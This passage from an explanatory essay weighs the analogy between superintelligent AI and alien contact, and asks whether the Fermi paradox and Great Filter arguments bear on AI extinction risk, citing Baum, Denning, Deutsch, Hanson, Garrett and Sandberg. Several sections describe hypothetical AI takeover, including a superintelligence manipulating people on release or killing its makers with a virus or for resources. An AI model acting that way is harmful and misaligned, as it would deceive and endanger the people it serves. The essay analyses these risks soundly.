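Even unselfish aliens could cause some of the harmful outcomes. A civilisation that cared equally about all living things might conclude that it could support more life by using our resources itself, which would kill us. Similarly, a prediction that advanced AI will be good doesn't imply that it will be good for us.

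The list contains many more ways for contact to go badly than to go well, but Baum and colleagues warn that this doesn't make harm likely. They give no probabilities, but they do argue that some outcomes are more likely than others. They think that we would almost certainly lose a war with aliens able to reach us, and that a runaway alien AI would be very unlikely to have aims that happened to benefit humans. They also think a shortage of resources is less likely to lead aliens to destroy us, because a civilisation that kept expanding rapidly would probably collapse.

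Baum and colleagues can still give some advice without probabilities. They suggest that first messages should stick to simple mathematics and leave out details of human biology, which a hostile listener could use to design a weapon. We lose very little by leaving DNA out of a message, so the precaution is worth taking even if such listeners are improbable. We would lose more by cancelling all messages, or all work on advanced AI, so that decision requires at least a rough idea of how probable the harm is.

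### Predicting what has never happened

Baum and colleagues hope that studying many scenarios will train people to recognise patterns if contact ever happens. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning is more sceptical. In "Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented", her chapter in *Astrobiology, History, and Society* (2013), edited by Vakoch, she asks whether such forecasts are much better than ancient attempts to read the future in animal entrails. She thinks that when the search for life in space began, it was useful for scientists to consider how a discovery might affect society. They now know the main possibilities and can't fill in the details until someone finds aliens. Denning worries that more predictions will give "false assurances that we have answers which we do not." She would rather scholars worked on problems closer at hand.

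*Ten Thousand Revolutions* (Denning, 2006) explains why intelligent people disagree so widely about alien civilisations. There are no data on aliens, so the disagreement comes from different ways of reasoning about the history of the Earth. Physical scientists are comfortable with bold guesses because they expect a test to separate the good ones from the bad. Historians and anthropologists often can't run a test, so they build their theories cautiously from the evidence they have. The bold approach works well when a failed test does no harm, as when a telescope detects no signal, but it is a poor guide to METI or superintelligence, where a failed test might itself be the disaster.

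Analogies with the Earth have misled people before. In his preface, Vakoch recalls that around 1800 the astronomer William Herschel and the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel both thought other planets might be inhabited because they resembled our own. Herschel believed the Sun had solid ground beneath bright clouds and the Moon had mountains and seasons, so he allowed for life on both. Hegel believed the Sun was made of light and the Moon of fire, and that neither had air or water, so he ruled out life on either. Herschel knew the Moon had no oceans, but decided that its inhabitants must be unlike us. The two men reached opposite answers by the same method because each chose which similarities counted. Later astronomers settled the question by observing the Sun and Moon more closely.

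Denning's objection is weaker for AI than for aliens. Nobody can learn the details of an undiscovered civilisation, but engineers can study how AI systems acquire their aims and whether a fix for one fault still works in a larger model. Her warning applies best to detailed stories about a superintelligence that no existing system resembles. Such stories can make people feel prepared for a danger that may take a quite different form.

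### Columbus and his critics

Hawking also relied on an analogy with the Earth when he warned in 2010 that a visit from aliens might go as badly for us as Columbus's arrival in America went for the people already living there. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, notes that this and Hawking's 2014 warning that full AI could end the human race might together imply that we should neither look for advanced civilisations nor try to build superior machines. The geographer Jared Diamond, whom Baum and colleagues quote, had made a similar comparison in 1999. He thought aliens might kill, infect or enslave us, or put us in museums, as humans have done to unfamiliar peoples, chimpanzees and gorillas.

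The conquest of the Americas shows that a technologically stronger society can ruin a weaker one, even if few of its members set out to, but it has several weaknesses as evidence about aliens or AI. Smallpox and other diseases to which Native Americans had no immunity caused many of the deaths, whereas alien microbes might be unable to infect us. Cortés had many thousands of local allies when he conquered the Aztec capital. The Europeans were also no more intelligent than the people they defeated, so the conquest shows what ships, weapons and germs can do but provides little evidence about superior intelligence.

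People who use the analogy also tend to choose the worst cases. Norse settlers reached Newfoundland about a thousand years ago and soon left. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, Japanese craftsmen quickly learned to make them, and a century later the Japanese government had expelled the Portuguese. Counting these encounters alongside Columbus's would give a less alarming base rate. A radio conversation across light years also has little in common with any of these encounters.

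The physicist David Deutsch replied to Hawking in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, asking what the aliens would come to steal. He argues that a civilisation able to carry cargo between stars could surely turn one chemical element into another, so it would have no use for our gold, oil or water in particular. It could want only the solar system's matter, most of which is in the Sun, and every star has plenty. Even if it were collecting whole stars, it could skip the few with inhabitants and lose almost nothing. Deutsch adds that hiding has dangers too, because a friendly civilisation might send robots to mine our solar system if it thought nobody lived here.

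He also rejects the idea that we might seem like insects to advanced aliens. He thinks any being that can create explanations can in principle understand whatever can be understood, so nothing could be to us what we are to animals.

Deutsch's point about resources is a good argument against the fear that aliens would come here to take ours, but it applies poorly to AI. For aliens, the Earth is one distant planet among billions. A superintelligence built here would start on our planet, using our power stations and factories, and would have to go out of its way to get matter from anywhere else. It could perhaps leave us alone later without giving up much, but by then people might already have lost what they need to live. His other argument also has a gap, because a machine might be able to defeat us just by thinking much faster, even if none of its thoughts were beyond us in principle. Two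 chess players may both be able to understand every move, but one who has a year to think about each will beat one who has a second.

### How AI differs from aliens

A superintelligence will exist only if people build one, whereas people could not stop aliens from arriving. The comparison with the arrival message is most misleading here, because its recipients can only prepare, while people can avoid the danger from AI more easily by slowing down or stopping its development. Developers can also try to give AI the aims they want, which nobody could do for an alien species. On the other hand, a civilisation that has crossed the stars has presumably survived its own technology for a long time, and Baum and colleagues take this as a reason to expect it to be cooperative. A new AI system has no such record. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build a superintelligence, and there is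 no equivalent incentive to hasten the arrival of aliens.

AI systems learn from human writing, while aliens would share none of our history and might not be able to communicate with us. A system that has read millions of accounts of kindness and cruelty has at least had the chance to learn what people care about. Barnett and colleagues would count this as a strong reason to expect human-like behaviour. But the system also learns how people deceive one another and what persuades them, so it could try to manipulate people as soon as it is released, whereas an alien would first have to study us for years.

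Engineers can also copy an AI system, run it a thousand times in an artificial situation, inspect its internal workings and retrain it. We could do none of this to visiting aliens. For present systems, this is the largest difference in favour of safety, and it lets us learn more about AI through experiments than we could learn about alien motives through telescopes. The advantage is less certain for superintelligence, and anyone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that engineers can't test the decisive conditions early will give it much less weight.

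Finally, the starship appears all at once, while AI improves gradually. Gradualists find this reassuring, but it can also hide a danger. Everyone would notice a hundred-mile ship in the sky, and governments would probably meet that day. AI may never cause such sudden alarm, and people may come to depend on it to run companies, power grids and armies before they agree that it is dangerous.

### A test for arguments

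The comparison is most useful for checking how someone reasons. Suppose a sceptic says that AI can't be dangerous because nobody has published a mathematical model of how it would kill us. Nobody could publish such a model for the starship either, and we would still want to know what was on board. The sceptic must give up the argument or name a relevant difference between AI and aliens. For example, the sceptic could say that we can test AI systems before we rely on them, which raises questions that experiments can help to answer.

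The same standard applies to pessimists. They can't show that a superintelligence will almost certainly kill us just by pointing out that it could and that nobody can prove it won't. Both points are also true of the starship's crew, but they wouldn't justify 99% confidence that the crew will kill everyone. For that, we would need to know something about what the aliens want. Similarly, a pessimist about AI needs a theory of how training produces dangerous aims, which the alien comparison can't provide.

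The comparison also cannot supply a probability. Suppose Mira guesses that the starship would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, or odds of 1 to 4, and starts from the same figure for superintelligence. Her estimate falls to about 2% if she thinks the differences between the two cases cut the odds to a tenth, and rises to 33% if she thinks they double the odds. The result depends on how she weighs those differences and on her initial guess about an event that nobody has ever observed.

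## Does the silence of the sky bear on the prediction?

Beings on other planets may have built a superintelligence long ago. Their fate would be the only evidence from outside our own history about what happens after one is built. Astronomers have searched for signs of other civilisations for more than sixty years and found none. Some people infer from this silence that AI destroys civilisations, and others infer that it doesn't.

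### Fermi's question and the Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos where all the aliens were, a puzzle now called the *Fermi paradox*. Ćirković (2009) writes in *Fermi's Paradox* that a civilisation would need between one million and 100 million years to settle the Galaxy, while the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and the typical Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is nearly two billion years older. If civilisations were common, at least one should have reached the Earth, or visibly altered the stars, long before there were humans.

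In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe. They include the first self-copying molecules, complex cells, sex, large-brained animals that use tools, and our own stage. Nothing among the billion trillion stars we might have heard from seems to have completed all nine, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls this barrier the Great Filter. In one of his illustrations, eleven hard steps with an average chance of 1 in 100 each give a 1 in 10^22 chance of passing them all.

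Our prospects depend on whether the improbable steps are behind us or ahead of us. If life almost never begins, we have already passed an improbable step. If many planets reach our stage, something must stop nearly all of them later. Hanson therefore thinks that finding alien life would probably be bad news.

*Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity* (2017) expresses the idea as a product:

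expected number of visible civilisations = N × p × q

N is the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, p is the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation like ours, and q is the chance that this civilisation leads to one visible across the universe. N is huge, so if we see nobody, p × q must be tiny. But q differs from the chance of surviving AI, because a machine that killed its makers and then rebuilt the stars would also be visible. Frequent takeovers of that kind would make q larger.

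### AI as the filter

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposes that AI is the barrier that keeps such civilisations rare. Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Galaxy and that they develop AI early, as we have. He expects AI to advance faster than space travel, because software can improve with few physical constraints, while a self-sustaining colony on another planet may take centuries. Each civilisation would then face the dangers of AI while it still lived on one planet, where a single disaster could kill everyone. The disaster might be a nuclear war that automated weapons escalate, or a virus released by a superintelligence that regards its makers as a nuisance.

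On these assumptions, Garrett estimates that a technical civilisation lasts 100 to 200 years. He then uses the *Drake equation*, which multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions, such as the share of suitable planets on which life begins, and by the lifetime of a civilisation. With optimistic fractions it becomes:

civilisations in the Galaxy now = 0.01 × lifetime in years

That gives one or two civilisations, few enough for present radio searches to have missed them.

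The lifetime is Garrett's guess about a race between two technologies, and other lifetimes fit the silence equally well. He notes that biologists often prefer fractions many orders of magnitude smaller than his. If the fractions for life, intelligence and technology multiply to one in a million instead of one in ten, civilisations could last a million years and still only one would exist at a time for every ten galaxies like ours.

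The standard objection is that a superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist. Garrett himself says that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the Galaxy. His explanation of the silence works only if the machines die with their makers or stay at home. A nuclear war might destroy both, but a virus would leave the machines running. So the scenario closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's warning explains the silence least well.

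The filter also has to be extremely reliable. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) points out that the paradox would remain almost as puzzling if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves. If 1,000 civilisations reached our stage and each had an independent 1% chance of spreading through the Galaxy, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. Ćirković prefers explanations in which one cause affects many planets at once, such as a burst of radiation that sterilises much of the Galaxy, over those that need a separate disaster on every planet. Garrett could answer that AI is dangerous for the same reasons everywhere, but he would still have to explain why the machines never spread.

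### Four hypotheses

The table compares four accounts of what usually happens elsewhere. Its figures are only illustrative. They are based on equal starting probabilities for the four accounts and the assumption that we would very probably have noticed an expanding civilisation.

| Hypothesis | Probability beforehand | Chance of an empty sky | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys its makers and expands | 25% | 1% | 0.5% |
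| AI destroys its makers and stays quiet | 25% | 90% | 47% |
| Civilisations survive AI and expand | 25% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Civilisations are very rare | 25% | 99% | 52% |

The empty sky is strong evidence against both kinds of expansion, but it can't favour one over the other, because it is equally unlikely under either.

The table may seem to support the warning, but only because it includes quiet machines and leaves out quiet survivors. A row where AI kills its makers ends at 47%, while a row where the makers survive ends at 0.5%. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that intelligent civilisations may be unable to sustain exponential growth, so they could last a long time without filling the Galaxy. If we add a row for quiet survivors, give it the same 90% chance of an empty sky and start all five rows at 20%, catastrophe and survival each end at about 32%, and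 rarity at about 35%.

The row for rarity doesn't specify how AI affects civilisations, so someone who becomes convinced that civilisations are very rare should not change their view of the warning on that account.

The silence of the sky can therefore help us assess the warning only if we know whether civilisations or the AIs that replace them are more likely to expand visibly. Suppose Nora thinks the warning has a 50% chance of being right, and that civilisations are equally likely to be common or very rare. She assumes that alien AI would treat its makers as ours would treat us. She is sure the sky would be silent if civilisations are very rare. The table shows how her estimate changes depending on what she thinks we would see if they are common.

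| Chance of an empty sky if AI destroys its makers | Chance of an empty sky if they survive | Nora's estimate for the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 42% |
| 50% | 10% | 58% |

There are reasons to choose either of the last two rows. Machines need no air or food, so they could travel between stars more easily than living things. A machine that killed its makers for their resources, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, would also have reasons to collect resources elsewhere. On the other side, a single machine that had eliminated its rivals would not face the competition that Hanson expects to drive expansion. He argues that a society with many competing groups will expand even if most of its members prefer to stay at home, because a few willing colonists are enough.

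Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) responds to Popov's claim that AI would not expand, because it would lack the human desire for prestige. The paper argues that rationality depends on one's goals, and that an AI meant to preserve life or knowledge could have good reasons to send out small probes or archives. Such quiet expansion would make an empty sky more compatible with machines that had killed their makers. But civilizations that survived AI could send the same probes, so quiet expansion needn't change the comparison between catastrophe and survival.

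### An argument from Copernicus

A 2026 LessWrong post, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, argues that the silence of the sky is a reason to worry less about AI. It assumes that humanity is not special (*Copernicanism*) and, as a rule of thumb, that trends tend to continue. If AI took over the Earth and its use of resources kept growing, the effects would eventually be visible from far away, perhaps as a star that suddenly dimmed or disappeared. If this can happen here, it has probably happened in countless other places, yet we see no such stars. The post concludes that, unless we are unique, something stops the growth first, and that we have plenty of reason to worry about this "Great Filter" but no good reason to worry about an AI takeover.

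The post treats the empty sky as evidence against machines that destroy their makers and expand, but not against civilisations that survive and expand. One commenter asked whether a destructive AI would be more likely to spread than a civilisation that avoided destruction. The post's argument depends on this being true, but the post doesn't show that it is. The commenter thinks the better conclusion is that other star systems are unlike ours, which is the hypothesis that civilisations are very rare. Ćirković similarly argues that a simple Copernican view, combined with gradual progress, must be wrong, because it implies that millions of planets in the Galaxy have civilisations billions of years old.

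The supposed limit on growth might also come too late to save us. The author thinks AI would become visible from afar at between a thousand and ten trillion times humanity's present energy use, and expects growth to stop within five to seven powers of ten. That would still allow AI to use far more energy than humanity does now, and killing everyone might take much less energy than that. The author replies that an AI would have only a narrow window in which to destroy humanity and then stop growing before it became visible, but a window of several powers of ten is not obviously narrow.

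Another commenter doubts that we would have noticed such machines. The commenter says that the most complete catalogue of individual stars covers about 1% of those in the Milky Way, and that astronomers have checked only tens of thousands of candidates for waste heat from machinery built around a star. Searches of whole galaxies are more informative about very large projects. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. An AI that had taken over a single star could easily have escaped notice, so the 1% in the first table is too low for anything but expansion on a vast scale.

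### What failed precautions would have left behind

If the filter lies ahead of us, other civilisations have probably tried to avoid it. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Great Filter* quotes Carl Shulman's remark that our adopting a strategy against the filter is strong evidence that the strategy won't work. Most civilisations at our stage would presumably have thought of the same strategy, and they failed. Knowing about the filter can't be enough to save us, since others could also have noticed the silence. The entry therefore recommends strategies that very few civilisations would have tried.

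*The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management* (Miller and Felton, 2017) connects the silence with the choice of precautions. The connection depends on whether a failed precaution would have left something we could detect. A treaty limiting AI would leave no such trace, so thousands of civilisations may have signed one and died anyway. But if thousands had built automatic transmitters that sent requests for advice to every nearby star for millions of years, and had then died, we should be receiving some of their signals. We receive none, so probably few of the civilisations that died tried this, and their deaths are little evidence that it fails.

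That doesn't make the transmitters a good plan. AI may have killed every earlier civilisation before it could build them, in which case we would probably be too late as well. If we are the first civilisation in the Galaxy, nobody has failed before us and we can learn nothing from the absence of remains.

Miller, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, adds that the Great Filter and an unfriendly AI are anti-correlated dangers, meaning that the more likely one is, the less likely the other is. This makes sense if an unfriendly AI would expand visibly, because it then could not explain why the sky looks empty. He suggests that convincing evidence for both dangers might be more reassuring than convincing evidence for only one. If at most one danger can be real, some of the evidence must be misleading, which is a reason to trust the rest less. The argument fails if an unfriendly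 AI can remain undetected.

### How surprising is an empty Galaxy?

Sandberg and colleagues argue that there may be no Fermi paradox for AI or anything else to explain. In their view, the apparent paradox comes from putting a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which the chance of a civilisation at any star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the middle value, 0.1, for all nine, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is practically zero. But if we let each factor vary across its whole range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. One or two very small factors are enough to bring the product close to zero, and a calculation that uses only middle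 values leaves out that possibility.

The real uncertainty is much wider, mostly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues give the rate at which life begins a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Before taking the silence into account, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The average number of civilisations in the Galaxy is still 27 million, because the Galaxy is very crowded in a small share of the possibilities. Even with the most optimistic published values for every factor except the origin of life, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy is 41%.

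"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" also calculates how the lack of any sign of other civilisations changes the probability that we are alone. Radio searches of nearby stars change it by only a few percentage points. The fact that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy can raise the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy to 99.6%, though that calculation assumes that civilisations tend to spread.

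More important for the warning about AI, the silence lowers the estimate of how often life begins more than the estimate of how long civilisations last. The median estimate of how often life begins falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the evidence used, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by a factor of two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct. The estimate for the origin of life changes most because we know far less about it than about the other factors. The conclusion would change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the earlier steps to less than about seven powers of ten.

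This leaves very little of the silence for AI to explain. If Nora had been 99% sure that civilisations are very rare, her estimate for the warning in the second row of her table would have fallen only from 50% to 49.9%. Their rarity doesn't make AI safer, because even the only civilisation in the universe can build a machine that kills everyone on its planet.

In *SIA doomsday*, Katja Grace (2010) reaches a more worrying conclusion from the *self-indication assumption*, the rule that our existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Suppose an early filter would let one planet in the Galaxy reach our stage, while a late one would let 1,000 reach it and then stop them. By this rule, someone who thought the two equally likely should favour the late filter by 1,000 to 1. Critics object that the rule can make people almost certain that the universe is crowded before they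 have looked at it. Even if we accept the rule, the late filter need not be AI, and it can't be an AI that goes on to spread visibly through space.

### Civilisations we could not yet see

The sky could also look empty while civilisations are expanding through much of the universe. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides civilisations into loud ones, which expand quickly and visibly alter the regions they control, and quiet ones, which don't.

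Hanson and colleagues assume that life must pass a number of hard steps to become advanced. If there are n steps, the chance of completing them all by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. With six steps, their middle estimate, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Most advanced life should therefore appear late, around stars that last much longer than the Sun, yet humans seem to have arrived surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues propose that this is because loud civilisations will eventually fill the universe, so a species like ours can arise only before they reach its planet.

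We don't see expanding civilizations because they travel almost as fast as their own light. Suppose one starts 100 million light years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, we could first see it after 100 million years, and it would arrive about 11 million years later. It already occupies most of the places from which it would be visible, so by an observation selection effect, species like ours mostly find themselves where they can't see it.

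Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations arise about once in every million galaxies and expand at more than half the speed of light. They estimate that these civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume and could meet us in roughly 200 million to two billion years. The LessWrong post rejects this model because any such civilisation in our local group of galaxies would have reached us already. But at one per million galaxies, we wouldn't expect the local group to contain one.

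If the model is right, the 1% chances in the first table are too low, because a sky without visible aliens is quite likely even when civilisations expand. If we raise both figures to 50%, the two expanding hypotheses end at 17% each instead of 0.5%. The model works the same way whether the colonists are living beings or machines that replaced them, so the silence is not evidence about which is more likely.

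It implies that we can expect even one other civilisation to have existed in our Galaxy only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilisations become loud. For us to expect one there now, the fraction must be below 1 in 10 million if quiet civilisations last a million years, and proportionally lower if they last less time. Garrett's civilisations last at most 200 years, so for us to expect one in the Galaxy now, no more than about 1 in 50 billion could go on to expand, whether it is the makers or their machines that do so.

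A radio signal from a nearby civilisation, or ruins on a nearby planet, would be worrying evidence about our future because it would suggest that many civilisations reach our stage and almost none expand, whether because they die, can't leave or choose to stay. To learn whether AI was responsible, we would need to know, for example, whether the builders had made advanced AI before they disappeared and whether their machines outlived them.
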